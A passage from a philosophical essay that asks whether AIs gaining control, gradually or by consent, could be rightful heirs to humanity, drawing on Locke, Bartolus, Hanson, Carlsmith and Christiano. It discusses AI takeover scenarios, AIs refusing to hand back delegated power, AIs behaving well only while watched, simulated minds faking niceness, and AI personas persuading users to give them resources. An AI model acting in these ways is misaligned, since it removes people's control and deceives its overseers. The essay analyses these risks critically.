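Some delegation of this sort has already begun. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the figure is rough because the company used its own models to rate the work. Leading a research task also involves far less control than running a company or a country. But a share like that can result from many separate decisions to hand over one more task, without anyone deciding on the total.

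Bartolus saw a human version of the problem in Italian cities and called it "tacit and veiled" tyranny. According to *Tyrania cicha i zawoalowana według traktatu De tyranno Bartolusa de Saxoferrato* (Szymańska, 2021), a captain of the people, a mercenary commander or a chief magistrate would gradually gather power while the old laws and offices formally stayed in place. He would try to keep that power for life and, if possible, leave it to an heir. Citizens often didn't notice at first, and even later many weren't fully aware who ruled them. Szymańska thinks Bartolus made this a separate category so that the law could be used against a man with little or no formal power before his rule was fully established.

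That precedent offers some support for stopping Case C early, but the veiled tyrant had a scheme that a court could try to uncover. Locke also had a schemer in mind when he described a ship that keeps returning to a course for Algiers, even after winds and leaks force it to turn away, until the passengers conclude that the captain means to take them there. In Case C the ship drifts to Algiers on the current, and the captain may not have expected to arrive there.

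Roman law gave a better title to land gained slowly than to land gained suddenly. If a river adds soil to a field so gradually that nobody can say how much arrived when, the soil belongs to the owner of the field. If a flood tears a piece off a neighbour's land and carries it across, the piece still belongs to the neighbour. Bartolus, who wrote a treatise on river land, compared proving such deposits to proving a tyranny. AIs that gained human power gradually might claim it by the same rule. But the rule makes sense for soil because nobody can trace the grains back to an owner, and because people with land on a river may gain as well as lose. Power is easier to trace. If a city council left its budget to software for twenty years, the council would still exist and the budget would clearly still be the council's.

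The line between heir and usurper is less clear here than it was for the alien fleet. The AIs in Case C have no title to the whole, but it would be odd to call them usurpers when each power came from someone entitled to lend it. If they return a power when humans ask for it back, they were our agents all along, but if they refuse, they are like the guest who came in peacefully and then barred the door. It is also possible that they would be willing to return everything but we could no longer run it, which seems likely if the loss is "effectively irreversible", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Nobody would then be keeping us out, but depending on AI rule wouldn't mean we had agreed to it, any more than a patient on a ventilator has agreed to whatever the hospital decides.

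### Who would have to agree

An open handover, as in Case A, avoids all these difficulties if the people who make it have the right to. A government's consent wouldn't be enough. Locke held that a prince or parliament that puts its people under a foreign power dissolves the government, because people formed the society to live under their own laws. His reason would apply to AIs even if they aren't foreigners, since the people would no longer make their own laws. So the people would have to decide for themselves, and it isn't obvious how many would have to agree.

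If all 8 billion people could vote on accepting an AI-led civilisation as humanity's successor and 90% were in favour, the other 10% would be 800 million people, more than live in Europe. In practice, fewer people would have consented, because about a quarter of the world's population is under fifteen. If those 2 billion children didn't vote, 90% of the remaining 6 billion would be 5.4 billion, or about two-thirds of humanity, and 600 million people would have refused.

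Requiring unanimous consent would give every person a veto, and no existing government could meet that standard. In Locke's solution, each person first agrees with the others to form a community that acts as one body, and the majority can then choose the government. Humanity as a whole has never formed such a community. A German who loses a vote in Germany has lost under rules she shares with the winners, but a Bolivian outvoted by the rest of the world could fairly object that Bolivia had never agreed to be bound by the result. It would be fairer for each country to vote separately, and for any country that rejected AI rule to keep its human government, though it might then have trouble competing with the rest. Locke also let a man reject the government of his birthplace if he gave up the property he had inherited there, but under a world government he would have nowhere to move to.

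A 90% vote might still be enough for a transfer of control. Minorities live under governments they voted against, and they accept this partly because they keep their lives and rights and may win the next vote. The 800 million in Case A would also keep their lives and rights, and they might win a later vote if humans could still withdraw the invitation.

A majority can't consent to replacement on everyone's behalf, because it has no right to end other people's family lines. Locke says that people can't give their rulers a power they never had, and that a father has no power over his child's life or liberty. Seven billion people have no more right to end their neighbour's family line than one person has. They can choose to have no children themselves, and the population would then shrink, but the neighbour's children would carry on. Even a vote of 99.9999% would leave 8,000 people who refused,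 perhaps enough to keep the species going. Unless the vote were unanimous, someone would have to force extinction on the people who voted no.

The unborn can't vote on a handover either, and at around 130 million births a year, nearly 4 billion people would arrive in the thirty years after it. Locke held that when a conquered father submits, his children remain free until they consent for themselves. Thomas Jefferson went further in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within nineteen years, and he concluded that every law should expire after that time. AIs whose mandate also expired every nineteen years would have a good answer to the complaint that people born later never chose them. No such remedy exists if AIs replace humanity, but it is also hard to wrong someone who never comes to exist. Living people who wanted grandchildren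 would have a stronger complaint.

### Persuasion by the beneficiary

A fair vote would have to be free of manipulation, and AIs are already very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

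The AIs were more persuasive than every group of humans. They moved opinion 8.2 points further than the ordinary workers did, and 4.6 points further than the debaters. Of the people who started out against a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Many of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, if at all, and were still less persuasive than the AI. The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

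The AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Persuading people doesn't make their consent invalid, and an AI that gives voters more facts may leave them better informed. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views but, worryingly, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. How strongly participants suspected their partner of lying or making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was wrong. If people agreed to AI rule after conversations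 like these, they might have agreed just as readily if the claims had been false.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading wouldn't help if a single vote settled the matter permanently, but it is a good argument for voting more than once. Sweden changes its constitution only if parliament passes the same text twice, with a general election in between. A delay would help less if people kept talking to AIs between votes, as hundreds of millions now do every week. The experiments used strangers in paid online chats and ordinary political issues, so they don't show how voters would respond to an AI asking for power over them, which might make them more suspicious.

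Courts are suspicious of a gift when the person who receives it also advised the giver. In the 1870s an Englishwoman named Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood whose rules required poverty and forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission, and she gave it about £7,000. Nobody had lied to her or threatened her. In 1887 the Court of Appeal held that, because she had had no independent advice, she could have reclaimed what was left of the money if she had not waited too long after leaving. People who asked AIs whether to put AIs in charge would be in much the same position, and they might not find an independent adviser if AIs had by then become the best advisers on everything.

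Kulveit similarly warns in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* against confusing progress on persuasion with progress on moral philosophy. He writes that you probably wouldn't want OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o to run the future, yet some of its personas had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A later system might be far more convincing without being much wiser.

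Fear can also invalidate an election. Bartolus of Sassoferrato held that proof of fear could void an agreement, and he considered how an election had taken place as well as whether it had followed the formalities. He would not recognise a lord who had occupied the city's fortresses before the citizens voted. AIs that already ran the power grid and the hospitals before a referendum on the succession would have similar power over the voters, even if they never mentioned it.

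### Agreement under pressure, and for good

Free choices can also add up to an outcome nobody wanted. Suppose two rival firms each earn 10 if both keep humans in charge. If only one delegates its decisions to AIs, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. If both delegate, each earns 8. Each firm therefore earns more by delegating, whether its rival keeps humans in charge (12 instead of 10) or delegates too (8 instead of 2). So both delegate and earn 8, when they could have earned 10. The numbers are invented, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement eventually lose their places to those who don't.

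Pressure alone doesn't void an agreement. A man who sells his house because he has lost his job has still sold it. The two managers agreed to delegate within their own firms, and customers and shareholders should treat those decisions as binding. But neither manager agreed to a world in which both had delegated, and both would have had reason to sign a binding rule against it. The same goes for two countries deciding whether to let AIs command their armies. A joint decision by everyone affected would be far better evidence of consent than any number of separate ones, because the choices would include the option they all prefer.

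Permanence makes all these defects more serious. People can validly agree to irreversible things, such as giving away a kidney, but in England a living donor must first see an independent assessor, and the kidney is the donor's own. In Locke's example, a traveller may kill a robber who threatens him with a sword, even if the traveller has less than twelve pence in his pocket. But he may not even hurt a man who was holding £100 for him and refuses to give it back, because a court can return the money but can't bring a dead traveller back to life. Humans might reasonably risk a handover on an imperfect vote if they could reverse it later, as a court could return the £100. If they couldn't reverse it, they would need to get the vote right the first time, because the AIs would control the only court left to hear a complaint.

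### Leaving the choice to later humans

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit doubts that successionists would get their way through a vote. He argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main routes to succession are "force or trickery", and neither would make it right. This is plausible if succession means that AIs replace humans. But his argument leaves out a way for control to pass to AIs that requires neither force nor trickery, which he and his colleagues had described at length earlier the same year.

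He also denies that people now alive have any right to make extinction-level decisions for everyone who might come later, and against the wishes of ancestors who struggled and suffered to get us here. Those wishes are doubtful support for his view, since many of our ancestors would have been appalled by religious freedom. His argument about timing is better. Humans could become much smarter and wiser, and humanity as a whole has even more room to improve. If a wiser humanity chose some kind of handover after reflection, that would be very different from what he calls "handover to moloch", where Moloch is a nickname for competition that leads everyone to an outcome nobody wanted. He thinks that for now we should leave the decision to smart and wise humans and work on producing more of them.

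Refusing to hand power to AIs also decides for future people. People born in 2200 into a world that humans still run won't have chosen that either, and if AIs would have prevented their wars and cured their diseases, our caution will have left them worse off. But refusing is less final, because our descendants can still hand over power later, whereas they may be unable to get it back once we've given it away.

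Waiting has this advantage only as long as it keeps the choice open. The choice would close if a human dictator used obedient AIs to make his rule permanent, as Alexander fears, or if Case C ran its course while people were still becoming wiser. Somebody would also have to judge when humanity had become wise enough, and every generation could say that it wasn't yet. And if people change as much as Kulveit hopes, those who finally choose may have so little in common with us that it is unclear why we should trust them with the choice more than the AIs.

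## How far values may change before the heirs are strangers

Change in what a society or its members care about is usually called *value drift*, and human values have drifted a great deal without AI. In 1500 English law allowed the authorities to burn heretics, and few people in England seem to have objected. Their descendants now run the country on principles that most people in 1500 would have called godless, but nobody thinks this makes the descendants usurpers. Anyone who refuses to call AIs our heirs because they might come to want different things has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to our great-great-grandchildren.

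In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases debates in which Robin Hanson lists what the ancients would dislike about us. We no longer worship their gods or respect family lineage, we talk back to authority, and we are more promiscuous and self-indulgent. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that such changes mostly concern means, and that people have kept core values such as experiencing happiness. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. That seems to conflict with Aristotle, who made happiness the aim of human life, although he meant living well rather than feeling good. Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Mowshowitz thinks something in the way humans adapt to their surroundings has kept most past societies within a range he can accept.

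### The charge of "othering"

Hanson thinks that people who fear the values of future AIs more than those of distant human descendants are "othering" the AIs, or treating them as a hostile tribe. He says that hate and intolerance "aren't overly strong terms" for this. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's reasoning. People expect AIs to be more likely than future humans to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to have aims that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson believes both expectations are false, so he attributes the extra fear to arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

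Carlsmith answers that difference is sometimes a good reason for fear. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you may reasonably try to keep him away from power, and tolerance doesn't require you to do otherwise. Some differences also matter morally, which is why we may eat apples but not babies, and own laptops but not slaves. So Hanson has to show that AIs won't differ from us in the ways that matter.

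Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them for jobs made for people, and because laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer AIs' values from the jobs they do. An AI accountant has to behave like a good accountant, at least while somebody is checking, but many different aims could produce that behaviour. Laws might also restrain AIs less once AIs had most of the hard power. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson compares AIs to children, whom we press to act as if they shared our values until they actually do. But children, unlike AIs, have the same kind of brain as their teachers.

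Hanson also argues that future humans will be stranger than we suppose, and Carlsmith is more sympathetic to this argument. Suppose that even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants made a world as worthless to us as one full of paperclips. Someone who cares how the future goes should then worry about future humans as well as AIs, and try harder to influence what those humans will value. Hanson has a case for treating the two fears alike, but we could do that by worrying more about future humans instead of less about AIs.

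Hanson has compared influencing the values of people who don't exist yet to brainwashing and lobotomy. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never exists. Carlsmith finds training present AIs more troubling, since it doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch. He also shares some of Hanson's discomfort at one generation deciding so much for later ones. According to Lantz, Hanson thinks such control is neither feasible nor fair, and asks how things would have gone if people in 1960 had decided what all later computers could be like.

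One of Carlsmith's readers added that people who fear "the AIs" treat them as a single bloc. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. AIs might be just as divided, which would make a united seizure of power less likely. But a crowd of AIs with assorted aims could still leave nothing we value. Carlsmith wonders whether an ecosystem of different office supplies would be much better than one of paperclips.

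### Why AI values might drift further

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued that value is fragile. He meant that a mind could have nearly all of our values and still make a future we would find worthless because it lacked a single one. In his example, a powerful AI that shared every human value except boredom with repetition might work out the best possible experience and replay it forever, with no unpleasant moments but nothing new.

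If he is right, AI drift differs from human drift because inborn dispositions limit how far humans can drift. People in 1500 disagreed with us about heresy, but they got bored, loved their children and resented unfairness, and no preacher could have stopped the next generation from being born with the same dispositions. Babies start with much the same dispositions in every culture and period, which would explain why Mowshowitz finds most past societies bearable. An AI has these dispositions only if it acquires them from its makers or from human data, so it could lack something that no human society has ever lost.

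The argument has weakened in one respect since 2009, when it was natural to imagine programmers leaving boredom off a list of values. Language models now learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and can explain at length why an eternity of one song would be horrible. An AI that can describe a value may still not act on it, but the value is less likely to be left out by oversight. Hanson considers the paperclip maximiser a cartoon, because he can't imagine what kind of competition would favour it. Humans could also lose the inborn nature that limits how far their values drift. Gene editing might change what babies are born with, and people who had copied their minds into computers could edit the copies.

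### How small changes add up

Suppose a society starts with 100 values, and each generation keeps 90% of the original values that reach it. The second generation has 90 of them, the third has 81, and the fourth has about 73. After 20 steps, or 500 years at 25 years per generation, about 12 remain. The society has lost most of its original values, even though no parents saw their children drop more than a tenth of those they had kept.

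For AIs, a generation might be the time between one model and its replacement. If that is a year, the same rate of loss per generation would erode values much faster than it would among humans.

| Time since the start | Share left, 25-year generations | Share left, one-year generations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 90% | 7% |
| 100 years | 66% | 0.003% |
| 500 years | 12% | practically nothing |

The AIs would reach 12% after 20 years, within the working life of the people who invited them to take over. They would have to keep about 99.6% of their values each year to lose no more in 25 years than humans do.

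These figures assume that the rate of loss never changes, that lost values never return, and that we can count values and treat them all as equally important. All of these assumptions are doubtful. If each lost value had a 10% chance of returning each generation, the share of values remaining would level off at half. If human biology protected 30 of the 100 values and the other 70 could drift, about 39 would be left after 20 generations. Yudkowsky would add that it matters which values are lost, since a society could lose a hundred rules of etiquette more safely than its dislike of cruelty.

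AIs could also lose far less of their values from one generation to the next than we do, because computers can copy a file without error. If they wanted their successors to have exactly the same values, they might achieve it, and those values would be unchanged after a thousand generations. The danger then would be that their first mistakes became permanent. In Lantz's game *Universal Paperclips*, the player is a paperclip maximiser whose offspring drift away from its goal and become its enemies. Lantz thinks these Drifters are the game's heroes, if it has any, because they can change.

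Hanson also pointed out to Grace that how many values a society has lost depends on how broadly they are described. Someone who likes a particular song may not mind its disappearing as long as people still like hip hop. She may not mind losing hip hop if there is still music, or even music if people enjoy something else as difficult and expressive. Hanson can find no principle for deciding which level to use. A society that has lost 88% of its values at the level of songs may have lost none at the level of music, and at a high enough level even a paperclip maximiser shares our interest in getting things done. Grace answered that people have reason to preserve whatever they actually value, but Hanson doubts that we know what that is.

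### Three tests of continuity

Continuity of values could mean at least three things. A *likeness test* requires the values at the end to resemble those at the start. An *approval test* requires each generation to approve of the next one's values. A *method test* allows any amount of change, as long as it comes about in ways the earlier generation respects, such as argument and experience.

The society with 100 values fails the likeness test after 20 generations, but it could pass the approval test at every step, since most parents can put up with a child who disagrees with them about one thing in ten. Approval between each generation and the next doesn't guarantee approval across several generations. A woman may approve of her daughter's values, and the daughter may approve of her own son's, while the woman is appalled by her grandson's.

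The abolition of slavery is a useful case because nearly everyone now thinks it was an improvement. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature, so on the likeness test, abolition makes us worse heirs of the Greeks. Abolition also does badly on the approval test, because slaveholders in the American South went to war to keep slavery. But that result depends on whose approval we count, since every one of those generations included enslaved people, who didn't need to be persuaded that slavery should end.

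The method test gives a better result, though a mixed one. In 1688 a few Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery by appealing to the Golden Rule. Their slaveholding neighbours professed the same rule and could hardly object to the method. But armies did much to end slavery in the United States, and in Haiti the slaves freed themselves by revolt. According to Lantz, Hanson thinks this is typical. He regards argument as a weak cause of changing values and believes that people mostly go along as the world around them changes.

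Carlsmith describes a version of the test that doesn't depend on what caused the change. If we could sit down with Aristotle and explain why slavery is wrong, would he come to agree? He might, since he himself mentions people who thought slavery unjust because it rested on force. His own defence of it also relied on a claim about what some people's minds lack, and evidence could refute that claim. The weakness is that we can't carry out this test. We can only imagine persuading Aristotle, and the Aristotle we imagine may give in too easily.

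Indoctrination shows why the likeness test isn't enough. A sect that drills its children until they are unable to doubt can keep its values unchanged for centuries, with every generation pleased with the next. The sect would also pass the method test if its founders respected drilling. The method test therefore needs a minimum standard, and a reasonable one is that the method must leave people able to notice and correct mistakes. *Future Generations* (Partridge, 2001) recommends a moral education of this kind, which teaches the skills for finding answers rather than the answers.

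Ordinary schooling also works largely by pressure, as Hanson could object, but many people abandon the religion or politics they grew up with, and a school that leaves them able to do so meets the standard. The same standard could apply to AIs. If their makers trained them so thoroughly that they could never question their values, the AIs would pass the likeness test perfectly, for the same reason that the sect does.

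### Why every society likes how it turned out

From the late fourteenth century the Ottoman Empire took Christian boys from Balkan villages, converted them to Islam, and trained them as soldiers and officials. Some became grand vizier, and many were presumably glad of the career. That doesn't show the empire was right to take them, because the training had also formed the values by which they judged it.

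Hanson likes to ask whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make the future more Greek. Carlsmith replies that we are, but that nearly anyone is glad to have ended up with their own values. If we carelessly set in motion a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be grateful that we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had let us turn out as we did.

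If reason had little to do with how values changed, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after hearing everything we could say. If we followed their example, we would let our descendants become people who would horrify us even after full reflection. Hanson can still say that each generation should choose for itself, and that trying to prevent this would do more harm than good. But he can't support his view by pointing out how pleased we are with the values we ended up with.

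Drift can also look like progress to the people at the end of it. Suppose a society has 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and in each generation ten answers, chosen at random, flip. Nothing is getting better, but people who look back will find that their parents agreed with them on 90 questions, their ancestors five generations ago on about 66, and those ten generations ago on about 55. They could easily conclude that history had been moving steadily towards the truth, and AIs that looked back on us after centuries of random drift could conclude the same.

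People who have held both views provide better evidence because they can compare them. John Newton captained slave ships, and in 1788 he published a pamphlet against the trade, describing what he had seen and done and giving reasons that his former colleagues could check. A convert's word still isn't decisive, because people also convert in the other direction. Plenty of liberals became fascists in the 1930s, for example.

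### Duties to people who don't share our values

The philosopher Martin Golding argued in 1972 that we have duties to future people only as far as they belong to our moral community, which requires them to share our conception of the good. On his view, our duties weaken for more remote generations because we can be less sure that they will share it. Forrester (2016), in *The problem of the future in postwar Anglo-American political philosophy*, describes this as a return to an old idea of community that included the living, the dead and the unborn. She also reports Brian Barry's complaint that Golding's view excludes anyone whose way of life we wouldn't recognise as belonging with ours. In a footnote, *Justice and Future Generations* criticises Golding's account for "an odd and undesirable form of relativism", presumably because it makes what we owe people depend on whether they agree with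 us.

Golding's view is least convincing about harm. Lancaster University's course notes *IEP 511* point out that it would be wrong to leave later people nuclear waste that we know will hurt them, even if no trace of our culture survives. Strole, in *Rights, Obligations and Future Generations*, imagines that we launch a satellite set to explode in 200 years and kill many of the people alive then. Their opinions about the good life make no difference to whether we may do it. Strole holds that we have a duty not to harm them because they are rational and autonomous, but that we have duties concerning the special values of our own society only to the next generation.

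His division is helpful for AI successors. If AIs were rational and autonomous, we would have a duty not to harm them however strange they became, but no duty to leave them the world. Golding's emphasis on shared ideals fits the bequest better than the duty not to harm. In an example from Bryan Norton, which Lancaster University's notes also use, one generation saves a rare wetland and the next drains it to build a drive-in McDonald's. The first generation passed the land on safely but still failed. Humans who handed the galaxy to AIs that cared for nothing humans had wanted from it would have failed in the same way. But Golding may ask for too much agreement. Avner de-Shalit holds that a community can survive deep disputes if its members still argue within a common framework.

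The neuroscientist Erik Hoel demands more continuity than that. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (The Intrinsic Perspective), he treats it as a moral axiom that the future must stay recognisably human. He argues that our ethics stops applying to beings too unlike us, and asks what murder would mean for a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which a civilisation passes if Shakespeare's plays still reflect something of its life and its members can still appreciate them.

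He rejects three of the four futures he considers. In the first, rich parents have chosen genes that make their children more intelligent and attractive but less empathetic. In the second, unconscious machines do the thinking, and in the third, all minds have merged into a single brain. In the future he accepts, humans live for centuries and settle the galaxy but still fall in love and quarrel with their parents. He admits that this future might also have religious wars and another holocaust.

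Hoel's two main claims don't fit together well. If we can say nothing interesting about the ethics of inhuman societies, we can't also say that they would be horrors. At most, we can say that we should avoid them because we don't know what we would be choosing. A society can also pass his test without being decent, as Vienna did in 1943, when the Burgtheater staged *The Merchant of Venice* as Nazi propaganda. One reader objected that human nature is the problem, since it makes a small inconvenience now feel more real than a future catastrophe, and that we may have to become less human to save humanity. By Carlsmith's standard, someone who gave up that short-sightedness after thinking about it would not have become a stranger, however odd the rest of us found her.

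### Christiano's good successor

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked which AIs we could reasonably hand the universe to even if they weren't trying to do what we want. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If we score extinction as 0 and an aligned AI as 1, a good successor has to score at least 0.9. Christiano was thinking mainly of what the AI would do with distant stars and galaxies, and he left aside what would happen to people on Earth, so a good successor in his sense could still be a usurper.

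He thinks many people are too optimistic because they picture AIs as children. It would be just as accurate to picture them as corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit, or of a goal that began as profit and has since changed. He also worries that companies will build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and that people will confuse caring about an AI's welfare with approving of whatever it chooses to do.

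Still, he believes that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, mainly because of the golden rule. He would be uneasy if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri, much as he would if one country cheated another. An AI that is hard to align may be in the position of those aliens, and our only advantage over it would be that we got here first.

Christiano illustrates the idea with a plan he calls completely insane. We would simulate the Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. We would then test whether its people were "nice", meaning that in our place they would give a simulated civilisation control rather than risk extinction. If they passed, we would show them the real world and give them control of it. If every civilisation did this, they would only be swapping planets, and the test would stop selfish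 ones from gaining planets without giving any up. If only one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take ten times the resources. Christiano adds that we can't be sure we aren't inside such a test, which gives even selfish people a reason to behave well.

The simulated people would have no ancestors among us and would not have learned their values from us. But the same kind of process would have formed them, and Christiano suspects that this is most of what matters. He doubts, for instance, that their lives would be worth less because their planet was 10% smaller. If he is right, a successor could be continuous with us because of the kind of process that formed it, even if its values had nothing in common with ours.

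Christiano's proposal depends heavily on the word "nice". *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay drafted partly with GPT-4, objects that Christiano barely defines the word and that a simulated civilisation might fake niceness to get out of the simulation. The essay also notes that the simulations could contain suffering, perhaps an immense amount if they had to repeat the whole of evolution. Even if a civilisation passed without faking, the test would only show what it was like at the time, and it could be unrecognisable 500 years after being given control.

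Christiano prefers an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that is probably a good successor, because the aligned AI would keep our options open. He regards building a good successor as a plan B, and in 2018 he guessed that it might recover a quarter of the value we would lose by building unaligned AI. He added that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

One reader objected that the plan implicitly requires alignment. If we would welcome the simulated people because we expect them to love each other and make interesting things, we would be welcoming them because they share our values. They wouldn't count as aligned under Christiano's narrow definition, since they wouldn't be trying to do what we want. But the reader is right that any successor we would welcome must already share some of our values, because we can only judge it by those values.

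How much we and our successors must share remains open. Another reader suggested asking whether we could imagine wanting what the successor wants if only inessential facts about us were different. An opera lover can easily imagine having loved chess instead, but will find it much harder to imagine caring only about paperclips. People will disagree about which facts are essential, but this test at least allows a successor to differ from us in nearly all its tastes.

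### Case D

Case D is the same as Case A, except that after some centuries the AIs' values have changed beyond recognition. These AIs fail the likeness test by definition. Whether they pass the other tests depends on how their values changed.

Perhaps the AIs argued and experimented, and at each stage published reasons that interested humans could follow. Case D would then be like the abolition of slavery, and we might come to agree with the AIs if someone patiently explained their reasons. Or perhaps the AIs that won the most customers and computing power multiplied while the others disappeared, and nobody ever thought the new values were better. Then the AIs would have inherited very little from us except our position, even if every generation had been satisfied with the next.

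The original invitation doesn't automatically cover either version. A woman who gives her brother power of attorney can revoke it if he joins a cult, even if he joined after careful thought. The humans in Case D are free, so they can say whether they still want these AIs to govern them. They will have changed too, and may find the AIs familiar when we would find both the humans and the AIs strange. Their opinion of how the AIs govern them should count for more than ours, although it is open to the same doubt as the Ottoman officials' gratitude.

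Case D also can't be quite as extreme as it sounds. If AIs have left a much weaker people free for centuries and looked after its books and buildings, they still have at least one value we would recognise, unless something is forcing them to behave well.

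## Whether shared culture and taste matter

AIs could keep our values and still be bored by everything we have made, since people can be kind and honest without liking Bach. Whether that would matter depends on which part of human culture we mean. *Works* are things people have made, such as Bach's cantatas or the Iliad. *Practices* are things people do, such as mourning the dead, playing games or holding festivals. *Tastes* are what people enjoy.

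A work can survive even when almost nobody uses it. Hardly anyone performed Bach's St Matthew Passion between his death in 1750 and 1829, when Felix Mendelssohn conducted it in Berlin. A practice, by contrast, exists only while people keep it up. The ancient Olympics ended around the year 400, and the games that began in Athens in 1896 had no sacrifices to Zeus and no longer let athletes compete naked. Tastes can change within a generation or two, as they have in dance music.

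AIs might therefore keep every manuscript in perfect condition without ever holding a concert or a funeral. Even that would be worth something. We can read the Iliad because Christian scribes in Byzantium copied it for centuries without believing in its gods. But many people would want more from an heir. They might think that a love of Bach would show the AIs had minds like ours, that culture is part of what an heir inherits, or that somebody ought to carry on what the dead began. They might also just feel uneasy about an unfamiliar culture.

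### What a love of Bach would show

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander suggests that music is a spandrel, a by-product of how the human brain happens to work. If he is right, an alien who came to love Bach unprompted would probably have a mind like ours in some deep respect. We couldn't conclude much if it didn't love Bach, since a few people in every hundred get no pleasure from music, and we don't think worse of their characters for it.

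In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Kanad Chakrabarti doubts that our reasons for making art would apply to a superintelligence. He says humans make art partly to attract mates, bind groups together and teach the young. AIs wouldn't mate or have long childhoods, and if they could read one another's code they would have little use for anything as ambiguous as a poem. But he can imagine them making art for other reasons. They might simulate their human makers, much as we visit museums, or create things for aliens they expected to meet. Whether AIs made art therefore wouldn't settle whether they resembled us or wished us well.

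The evidence is even weaker for AIs trained on human writing. A model that praises Bach is doing what many people in its training data did, and it will praise disco just as fluently if asked. Yet people treat beauty as a sign of a human mind. In 2024 Alexander showed readers of his blog 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by image generators, and asked which ones a human had made. The median reader got 60% right, when guessing would have got 50%. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers and found that, of the 9,152 people who named a favourite and judged who had made it, 76.6% thought it was human work. Other people thought so about the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. The pattern appeared for all 50 pictures. Even among the readers most hostile to AI art, at least a third had chosen as their favourite an AI picture that they believed was by a human.

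Those readers named their favourite last, so some may have chosen it from pictures they had already decided were human. A poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed avoids this problem, because its 230 participants rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess a human. But they rated the AI's poems higher overall than the human ones, so the quality of a poem was a bad guide to who wrote it, and it would be a worse guide to whether the author cared about poetry.

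The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing helps explain what caring would involve. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he says that to value something, you must believe it is valuable, be liable to feel emotions about it, regard those emotions as deserved, and treat facts about it as reasons to act. We can't easily check an AI's emotions, but we can see how it acts when acting requires a sacrifice. During the siege of Leningrad, several botanists starved to death while guarding a collection of edible seeds and tubers that they wanted to save for later generations. An AI would show something similar if it gave up computing power to protect an archive when it had no reason to think any human would find out, or if it defended a forgotten composer against the usual opinion with reasons drawn from the music. A company could train a model to do these things for show, so no single act would be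 conclusive, but a long record of them in situations nobody had planned would be hard to fake.

### Whether it matters who made the work

If AIs went on composing after humans were gone, in a style no listener could tell from Bach's, some people would still feel that the tradition had ended. Researchers have studied a mild version of this feeling. In one study, cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 565 people rated the same paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the label said that an AI had made them.

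Readers don't always rate a story lower when they think an AI wrote it. For *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude write two stories of about 200 words each. Every participant read one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to no one. The final sample was 254 people, after the researchers excluded another 43 who had forgotten by the end who the author was supposed to be. On a scale from 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 when credited to the human, 4.52 when credited to Claude, and 4.37 with no author. Differences this small could easily be chance, though the study was also too small to rule out a slight penalty for AI. The label did change how much work people imagined had gone into the story. They guessed that the human had spent about 148 minutes on it and Claude about 6. Within each group, people who imagined more work tended to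 enjoy the story more.

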